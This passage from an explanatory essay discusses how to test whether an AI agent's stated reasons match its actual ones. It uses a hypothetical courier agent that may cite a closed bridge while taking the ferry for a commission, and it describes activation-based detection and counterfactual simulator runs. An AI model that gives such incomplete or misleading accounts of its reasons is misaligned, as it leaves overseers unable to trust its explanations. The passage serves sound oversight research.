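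One alternative is to look inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each step of its writing, and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from that activity. Another is to change the supposed reasons and watch what the agent does. An experimenter could run the courier's morning in a simulator with the bridge open or closed, and with or without the commission. If the courier takes the ferry only when the bridge is closed, its stated reason is probably the one it acted on. If it takes the ferry whenever there is a commission, even with the bridge open, the answer it gave the nurse was at best incomplete. These runs test counterfactuals, and unlike the mornings in the courier's records, they can be identical except for the bridge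 and the commission.

An action can be right even if the agent's rationale for it is false. With the bridge closed, the ferry was the best way to deliver the medicine, whatever the courier's reason for taking it. That may be all the nurse needs to know today. But before the clinic relies on the courier again, it needs to know the actual reason, because a courier that takes the ferry for the commission will also take it on mornings when the bridge is faster.

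The difficulty remains when engineers combine a BDI program with a language model. They can still see which plan the program adopted and which beliefs triggered it, but not why the language model included a ferry ticket in the plan or what a vision model classified as a barrier.
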